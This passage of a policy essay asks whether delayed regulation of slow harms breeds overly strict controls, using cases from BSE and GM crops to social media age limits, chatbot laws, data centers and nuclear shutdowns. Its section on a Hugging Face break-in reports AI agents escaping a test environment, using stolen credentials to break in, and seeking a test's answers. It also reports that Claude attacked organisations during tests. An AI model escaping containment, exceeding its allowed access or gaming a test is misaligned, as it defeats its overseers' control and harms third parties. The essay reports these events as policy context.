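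Nuclear power therefore only partly fits the argument about backlash. Accidents lowered public support, and Italy and Germany adopted bans. But most countries imposed conditions instead, and the American industry stalled mainly for commercial reasons. Whether the bans were too strict depends partly on how much pollution came from the coal that countries burned instead.

### Mad cow disease

British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed in 1988 and banned brain, spinal cord and other risky offal from human food in 1989.

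An official committee had concluded that year that BSE was very unlikely to affect people, though it warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion for years but said much less about the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. The victims were unusually young. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

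A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied. They had believed the risk to people was remote and feared causing a panic. The inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and stopped believing what the government told them about risk.

The inquiry also found that the reassurance had made beef less safe. Nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to carry out the precautions, so slaughterhouses and inspectors were sometimes careless about removing offal. Phillips recommended that governments be open about what they don't know, and trust the public to respond sensibly.

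Of the cases people cite as precedents for AI, BSE comes closest to a neglected long-term harm. People fell ill years after eating infected meat, and the infection spread unseen in the meantime. But vets found the disease early, and the government took the right kind of precautions within three years. Monitoring worked reasonably well, while the failures were in enforcement and in what ministers told the public.

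Britain then imposed strict controls. It barred cattle over 30 months old from the food supply in 1996 and banned the sale of beef on the bone in December 1997, although its own advisers thought the risk from beef on the bone was very small. In 2000 it created an independent Food Standards Agency, because many people no longer trusted a ministry that was supposed to look after both farmers and consumers. But by about 2000 beef consumption was already close to its earlier level.

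### The European halt on modified crops

In April 1996, two weeks after Dorrell's statement, the EU approved imports of soybeans that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. The first large shipments arrived that autumn. American traders had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, and soy was an ingredient in more than half of processed foods, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the modified beans.

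Opposition grew over the next three years. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports, and Austria and Luxembourg banned a modified maize that the EU had approved. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his study flawed. By early 1999 British newspapers were attacking "Frankenstein foods", and supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

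After October 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years, although it passed no law to stop approvals. Approvals needed the support of a large majority of member governments, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block them until there were rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The European Commission could have pushed applications through but chose not to. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and approvals resumed the next month with a type of sweet corn.

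A restrictive control can therefore take effect without a vote in any parliament if the existing procedure gives enough people a veto. Europe continued to import modified soybeans for animal feed throughout the halt, under the 1996 approval, so the halt was narrower than people often suppose.

### How much of it was spillover

The usual explanation is that BSE had destroyed trust in food safety officials, so people did not believe those officials when they said modified crops were safe. This is plausible, especially for Britain. Both cases involved an unfamiliar change to food, and in both, people had to rely on officials and scientists to judge a danger they couldn't see.

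Surveys support part of this explanation. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, review research from several developed countries in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept genetically modified food. People who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental groups were more opposed. But these studies mostly compare people at a single time, and dislike of modified food could lower trust in those who promote it. Poortinga and Pidgeon tested this in Britain in 2005 and found that trust in regulators was more a consequence of people's attitudes to modified food than a cause.

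The timing of sales in Britain also poses a problem for the BSE explanation. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée. Bruening and Lyons report in *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) that the shops sold more than 1.8 million cans, and that sales dropped sharply only in the autumn of 1998. If BSE had made Britons reject modified food, one would expect them to have stopped buying the purée in 1996.

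Austria had no known case of BSE until 2001, but in April 1997 about a fifth of its voters signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Switzerland had more BSE than almost any country outside Britain, yet in June 1998 two-thirds of its voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering. (Drug companies had campaigned hard against the limits, which would have affected medical research. In 2005 the Swiss did vote for a five-year ban on growing modified crops.)

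Several other causes probably contributed:

- **Consumer benefit.** The modified soybeans made weed control easier for farmers and earned money for Monsanto, but shoppers got nothing from them. The purée at least saved them money.
- **Choice.** People could decide whether to buy the purée, whereas the soybeans were in their food without their knowledge. The governments that blocked approvals asked for labelling and tracing, which suggests that choice mattered to voters.
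- **Campaigning.** Environmental groups were well organized in Europe, and supermarkets gave way to them quickly because each was afraid of losing customers to a rival.
- **Trade.** European farmers competed with American maize growers and lost little from the halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and it ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.
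- **Other food scandals.** In May 1999, a month before the five governments made their declaration, the public learned that Belgian chickens had eaten feed contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical.

Trade is the weakest of these explanations for public opinion, since few shoppers care about maize exports, but it helps explain why governments had little to lose by giving way. Lack of choice and lack of benefit may explain why shoppers accepted one modified food and rejected another, which BSE alone can't explain. BSE probably made matters worse by depriving officials of the credibility they needed to defend the crops.

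The link between trust and acceptance may also not carry over to AI. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and found that trust in the organizations developing and managing AI did not predict support for developing it, contrary to the research on earlier technologies.

The European halt only partly supports the argument about backlash. A slow harm was handled badly, trust fell, people demanded controls, and governments restricted a technology that nobody had shown to be harmful. But the harm came from cattle feed rather than modified crops, so European governments might still have stopped approving new crops even if Monsanto had monitored its soybeans perfectly and repaired every fault it found.

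## Social media and AI: which demands became law

European governments restricted genetically modified crops partly because of a scandal over beef. Social media is a more direct test of the argument about backlash, because governments restricted the same product that people suspected of causing harm. The suspected harm is also slow, since Instagram would probably take months or years to make a teenager depressed.

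### The evidence on teenagers

Depression among American teenagers began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, about the time most of them got smartphones. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that phones and social media were the main cause. Other psychologists have argued that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online, and that the links between technology use and well-being are very small. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

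The same data can produce both alarming and reassuring figures. The California Attorney General, who is suing TikTok and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), says that teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media face twice the risk of poor mental health. If half of all teenagers were heavy users, and 10% of them were depressed compared with 5% of the rest, heavy users would have double the risk, but heavy use would account for only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed. Neither figure shows whether social media causes depression.

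Better evidence on the cause comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened by a little under 0.09 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. But those students were older and used a simple website on a computer. The harm to teenagers is still contested.

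### From a leak to an age limit

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from Facebook (now Meta). One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other problems more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

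The company had a point, because its researchers had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of its effects. But Facebook had kept the research to itself while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that social apps could be good for mental health. The leak made it look as if Facebook had covered up a suspected harm. Events like this can open a policy window for a slow harm.

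Few laws followed at first. Because of a 1998 privacy law, American platforms set a minimum age of 13, but they mostly accepted whatever age a child gave. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design did not harm minors. The House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

Once the government introduced a bill, Australia moved much faster. Parliament set a minimum age of 16 about a week later, in November 2024, and the limit came into force on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop younger children from having accounts. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, according to AEI's *Is Australian social media age gating working*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank. Children and parents face no penalty. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece,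 Norway and Turkey had moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

### Early results in Australia

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Surveys suggest that compliance is well short of complete, even though these accounts outnumber Australia's roughly two million children aged 10 to 15.

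Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is evaluating the limit with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. For its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the limit took effect and about 1,000 of them again roughly three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The drop represents roughly 200,000 children, so many of the five million accounts must have been duplicates or unused, or were soon replaced.

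Most children who kept their accounts did not need to trick the platform. About half said it had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. eSafety Commissioner's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some children could repeat the same age check until they passed. The regulator is now investigating and has said it will move towards enforcement.

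A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the limit began. This figure is compatible with the regulator's 42%, because children can watch without an account or borrow someone else's, and the Newcastle study excluded children under 12. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the limit does not cover. Use might have risen among the younger teenagers too without the limit, so the limit may have had a little more effect than the slight fall suggests.

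The regulator found little change in children's well-being, and 65% of the children said the limit had not affected them. This is almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful, because only about 10% of children lost their accounts. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a large benefit, the average for all children would rise by only 0.02 (0.1 × 0.2), too little for a survey of this size to detect.

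Some results were more encouraging for the government. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. This may matter later, because many children join to avoid missing out. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. About 68% of parents supported the limit both before and after it began. The researchers will follow families for two years.

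### Whether delay made the limit stricter

The history of social media can be read as support for the argument about backlash. In that account, platforms ignored a slow harm for a decade, a leak showed that one of them had known about it, milder measures failed, and parents ended up demanding a ban. Fewer parents might have wanted one if platforms had checked ages properly and redesigned their feeds in 2015. Haidt's book also gave politicians a ready proposal, no social media before 16, just when many of them were looking for one.

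Comparing Australia with the United States counts against the idea that delay made rules strict. Australia had an online safety regulator from 2015, earlier than almost any other country, yet it adopted the strictest age limit. The United States had done much less nationally, and it had no national age limit when Australia's came into force.

Australia was also unusual because News Corp's newspapers there campaigned for an age limit in 2024, shortly after Meta had said it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. Like fossil fuel companies after Chernobyl, News Corp had its own quarrel with the industry under scrutiny, though that doesn't show that its newspapers were insincere.

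The rival view is that the limit is proportionate, and that it is strict mainly because the people at risk are children, rather than because of delay. The Australian government likens it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Most societies keep some products from children but let adults choose them, and on this view Australia should have set the limit when Instagram first appeared.

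Critics can answer that doctors know alcohol harms children, whereas the harm from social media is contested. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children first use social media may matter as much as restricting access. The comparison with alcohol is better at explaining why the age limit is popular than at showing whether it will work. The delay in legislating probably made the law easier to pass, but there is little evidence that it made the law stricter.

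### Chatbots for children and for therapy

Legislators reacted to chatbots much sooner than to social media. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

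California adopted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Legislators had introduced the bill in January, so it was already under consideration when the Raine case made the news.

On the same day that he signed this law, which set a condition on companion chatbots, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said this might amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots at all. Soon afterwards, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, which went further than the law required.

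These laws followed the deaths of particular teenagers. The gradual loneliness that researchers have looked for in chatbot users had no identifiable victims like these, although the three-hour reminders are partly meant to address it. Lawsuits have kept cases like the teenagers' in the news. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Fischer) describes the state's claim that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

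Illinois went further than California on a narrower subject. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. The law protects adults as well as children, so concern for children can't fully explain it. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. Its members had professional reasons to object to AI therapy and could also lose work to it. People in Illinois can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

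### Data centers

Some of the strictest AI controls in the United States apply to data centers. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 40,000 American homes use. The halt lasts a year, while officials work out permanent rules. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, calls it the first statewide halt. Texas has stopped connecting new data centers to its grid until it completes an audit, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods.

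Elsewhere, statewide halts on data centers have mostly failed. Legislators had proposed them in at least 15 states by August. Maine's legislature passed one, an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that she would have signed it with an exemption for a project at a former mill. South Dakota's legislature rejected a statewide halt and instead guaranteed local governments the power to regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

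Local governments have been much more willing to act. By August 2026, at least 76 cities, counties and towns had tried to pause or ban data centers, and most had succeeded, according to a tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Only three of the bans were permanent. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, paused new projects for 150 days and let existing ones continue.

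On 3 November, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 13 defeated measures that favored data centers and 27 approved measures that opposed or limited them. Twenty of the approved measures were restrictive controls: five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month halts. The rest mostly set conditions, such as a local vote before a very large project can go ahead.

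These contests make national opposition look stronger than it is, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where a project has already angered people. But opposition extends beyond those places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

People near a data center worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. These problems are easy to see, and they affect neighbors who can all attend the same council meeting. Slow harms from chatbots are harder to see and affect people who are spread out. Residents also object before the data center exists, so the backlash can hardly be a response to harm that companies left unaddressed for years.

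Another possible explanation fits the backlash argument better. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, suggests that the data center has become a stand-in for AI as a whole, because residents can vote on zoning but not on whether AI replaces junior programmers. The newsletter says that about 70% of people oppose data centers, including many with no project nearby. It also notes that many newer centers recycle their cooling water, yet water remains one of the best-known complaints.

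If this explanation is right, a company could pay for its own power lines and still lose the vote. Local officials have made matters worse by signing secrecy agreements that stopped them from naming the developer or saying how much electricity a project would need. But the explanation comes from commentary, and nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could ask residents to choose between a data center and a factory with the same noise, jobs and electricity use. If residents opposed the data center much more strongly, AI itself would be part of the reason.

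### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

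The damage was modest. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. But the incident was a very strong warning, because OpenAI, a leading company, had lost control of its own systems while testing them for danger. Anthropic also said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

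State officials responded with existing laws. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure. It relied on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against people who endanger a whole community.

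Much of California's case is about OpenAI's honesty. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the allegation is true, it could damage trust more than the break-in, because people forgive mistakes more readily than concealment.

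The fines might be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count them differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works, which could matter far more.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

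The broadest demand came in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced AI. The break-in may have strengthened the case for the bill, but prominent scientists and campaigners had already called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

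### Where strict demands succeeded

The table compares what people asked for with what they had got by early December 2026.

| Harm or event | Strictest demand | What governments did | How restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' mental health and social media | No social media for children | Australia barred accounts for under-16s | Age limit |
| Suicides of teenagers who used chatbots | No companion chatbots for minors | California required reminders and suicide procedures | Conditions |
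| Chatbots acting as therapists | No AI therapy | Illinois forbade it | Ban on one use |
| Electricity, water and noise from data centers | No new data centers | New York paused large ones; many localities paused or banned them | Halt or ban |
| Hugging Face break-in | Court orders to change OpenAI's practices | California sued; the EU asked for information | None yet |
| Fear of catastrophe from advanced AI | Ban on superintelligence | California, New York and Illinois passed laws that mostly require disclosure | Conditions |

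Strict demands seem to succeed mainly where children or local residents are affected, but this is at best a tendency, because there are few cases and the line between a strict condition and a ban is unclear. Data centers and Australia's age limit fit the pattern well. So do the rules for developers of the most advanced models, who face mostly duties to disclose, even though far more is at stake if the warnings about those models are right. California's choice on companion chatbots is an exception, because children were at risk and a strict bill reached the governor but did not become law. Illinois's therapy law is another exception.

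Which demands became law may depend more on who has the power to refuse. A town can reject a data center under zoning law it has used for decades, and it loses little except some tax revenue and construction jobs. Illinois already licensed therapists, so it could forbid unlicensed software from doing their work. The European halt on genetically modified crops also depended on an existing veto. A ban on advanced AI, by contrast, needs a new national law. Its supporters have to overcome opposition from some of the richest companies in the world and persuade politicians who fear falling behind China.

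Disclosure also suits legislators who don't yet know what else to require. If experts disagree about which safety test would catch a dangerous model, making companies publish their own plans is easier than writing a test into law.

Most Americans expect AI to cause job losses, but this expectation has led to few restrictions so far, and no town council can make a company hire people.

### Blocking the moderate rules

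While states were passing these laws, politicians in Washington tried to stop them through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year halt on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also called for a federal law to override them, but even this proposal exempted state laws on child safety and most of those on data centers.

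A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 offered more in exchange for limiting state laws. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of four leading AI companies twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats quickly opposed it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

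Blocking moderate rules could make strict ones more popular, since many voters prefer a ban to no rules at all. In Maine, after the governor vetoed a bill imposing a halt, voters approved three local halts and a partial ban in November. This is weak evidence for the effect because the vetoed bill was already strict. Voters were pursuing a strict demand by another route, and they might have voted the same way without the veto.

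California is a counterexample. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and made them liable if they did not. A year later he signed a milder law, based mainly on disclosure. The companies that fought the first bill got a weaker law, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. The failure of the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 also had not led to a national age limit for social media in the United States by the time Australia's took effect.

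Supporters of the backlash argument can reply that a few years is too short a time to judge by, since delay also served tobacco companies well for decades. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might be an early sign of stronger demands. But for now, except on data center construction, recent American law gives companies that oppose moderate rules little reason to expect stricter ones instead.

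## When a control is too strong

A strict law produced by public anger may still be the right one. The argument about backlash holds only if the law is also stricter than the harm warrants, and people who predict this rarely say how they would check. One testable definition is that a control is too strong if a lighter one would leave society better off, counting the harm each prevents and the benefits each destroys.

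### A worked example

Suppose a new AI product has a probability p of causing a harm of 100. A ban would prevent all of the harm but cause a loss of 15, mostly from missed benefits. Monitoring the product and correcting its faults would cause a loss of 2 but prevent only 60% of the harm. The expected loss is 15 with a ban, 2 + 40p with monitoring, and 100p if nobody does anything.

| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Monitor | Ban |
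|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 22 | 15 |

The ban is better than monitoring only if p is above 32.5% (2 + 40p = 15). If p is 20%, the ban is better than doing nothing, but it is too strong because monitoring is better still. This is easy to miss when campaigners compare a ban only with having no rules.

Two people who agree about everything except the probability p can disagree about whether a ban is justified. The one who puts p at 10% will call the ban excessive, while the one who puts it at 50% will call it necessary. Disagreements about the other numbers can have equally large effects.

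| Change to the example | The ban is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| The harm is 1,000 instead of 100 | 3.25% |
| Monitoring prevents only 10% of the harm | 14.4% |
| The ban costs 40 instead of 15 | 95% |
| The ban prevents only half of the harm | Never |

Irreversible harm belongs in the row where monitoring prevents only 10%, because monitoring helps much less if the damage is already permanent when somebody finds it. The last row describes a ban that people evade or other countries ignore.

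A ban can also be the right choice and later prove unnecessary. In the example, a ban is the best option when the probability of harm is 50%, yet half of such bans would guard against a harm that would never have happened. A false alarm, meaning a restriction imposed because of a risk that later proves absent or much smaller than feared, therefore doesn't show that regulators chose badly. A ban on something dangerous can still be too strong.

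### How often alarms prove false

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. It examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found only four false alarms, defined as cases where regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that the risk did not exist.

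The most dramatic example of a control that was too strong was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. Other officials feared that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

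In another case, the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder tumors in rats. Scientists later concluded that it did not cause them in people. The Department of Agriculture also had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. The disease did return, but it was much less severe. The fourth case was the slow approval of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation.

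Only irradiation is a clear case of a government holding back a technology. The saccharin rule required a warning label, and the other two cases did not restrict a product. The review is therefore weak evidence about how often bans are mistaken.

The cases also came mostly from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, so 4 out of 88 is the share of the critics' complaints that met a demanding definition of a false alarm. It does not mean that about 5% of regulations are false alarms. About a third of the cases remained scientifically unresolved, and Hansen and Tickner counted none of these as false alarms. If half of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 18. Oddly, the unresolved cases include mad cow disease, even though it had killed people.

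Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the review for calling many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they expect false alarms to remain rare.

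Even if they are right, a risk can be real and still too small to justify the control. They classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but that alone doesn't show how much it was worth spending to prevent the damage. They counted cases by whether the danger existed, but showing that a control was too strong requires comparing its costs with those of an alternative.

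### What closing reactors cost

Economists have made that kind of comparison for nuclear power. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and put the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal killed people.

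Whether the closures were too strong depends on the accidents they prevented. Suppose a severe accident would cost €300 billion. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, the low estimate, they would be worthwhile only if they removed at least a 1% annual chance of such an accident (3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). For ten reactors, that is one severe accident per 1,000 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years and had two accidents on that scale, one of them at a reactor of a Soviet design that Germany did not use.

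On these figures, the German closures were probably too strong a control. But the estimates are uncertain. A 2020 draft by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range. Germany could also have prevented many of the deaths by cutting pollution from its coal plants, so the deaths were partly due to its weak rules on coal.

In a 2015 survey cited in the same draft, more than 81% of German residents still supported the closures. This strict control on a frightening technology had increased deaths from coal pollution, a long-term harm that hardly anybody noticed. Such deaths are especially easy to neglect because each victim has a disease that is common anyway.

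Japan's shutdown after Fukushima raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions, because imported fuel replaced nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, found that people then used less electricity, especially in winter, and that more died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 largest cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28% of the population, so at the same rate the national total would be over 4,500.

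The study compares this with a projection of 130 deaths from radiation released at Fukushima. That is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, which could not undo an accident that had already happened. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of another accident, which might also have caused another deadly evacuation. An earlier version of the study put deaths from the first evacuation at 1,232, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

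The shutdown may have killed even more people in summer. To avoid blackouts, the government asked households to set air conditioners to 28°C and to use fans instead if they could. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different electricity-saving targets and linked the campaigns to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, many of them on very hot days.

Neidell and colleagues found no increase in summer deaths, but they looked only at the effect of higher prices. By He and Tanaka's estimate, prices explain just 10–30% of the fall in electricity use, and public appeals explain most of the rest. Much of the harm therefore came from how Japan handled the shortage. The government could have closed the same reactors and told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

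The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued that extreme caution seems workable only because people ignore some of the risks. Whatever replaces a restricted product has its own risks. Hansen and Tickner noted that delaying food irradiation did little harm to consumers because cleaner food factories could achieve the same result. Coal was a much worse substitute for nuclear power.

### Delayed medicines

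A similar dispute about medicines has lasted for half a century. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. An American regulator had refused to approve it without more evidence of safety. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

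Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes the critics Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call this law the worse of the two disasters. They argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the deformities, because thalidomide was unsafe, not ineffective, and that it has led to deaths by keeping useful drugs off the market. The mismatch between the law and the harm fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and thalidomide gave him the chance to pass his bill.

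The economist Sam Peltzman first made this case in 1973. His figures, in a table reproduced by Stanford University, show that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center in Chicago.

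Not all of the fall was harm caused by the law. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. British companies also became less productive in the 1960s, though by a smaller amount, so something besides American law probably contributed to the fall.

The main disagreement is over how much a lighter control could have prevented. Representative Henry Waxman, who wrote several of America's food and drug laws, argued that acting against misleading claims after a drug is on sale can't protect people from unsafe and ineffective products. If he is right, monitoring would have prevented far less than the 60% in the worked example, and the law looks much better than it does in Peltzman's account.

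The right level of strictness also depends on the disease. Regulators usually accept at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 opinion piece, cites a calculation that the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be 23.9–27.8%. The disease kills most patients quickly, so they lose little by trying a drug that fails. The same limit would be dangerously high for a headache pill that millions of healthy people might take.

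Congress and the regulator later kept the requirement for proof but made approval faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the approved products had used a special designation or an expedited route. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, judged that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. He also pointed out that many people use unapproved treatments that may be unsafe while they wait for an approved one. Illinois's ban on AI therapy could have a similar effect if people who can't afford a therapist turn to general-purpose chatbots.

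### Early rules that loosened

Governments sometimes loosen strict controls once scientists know more. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict safety rules. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 but relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

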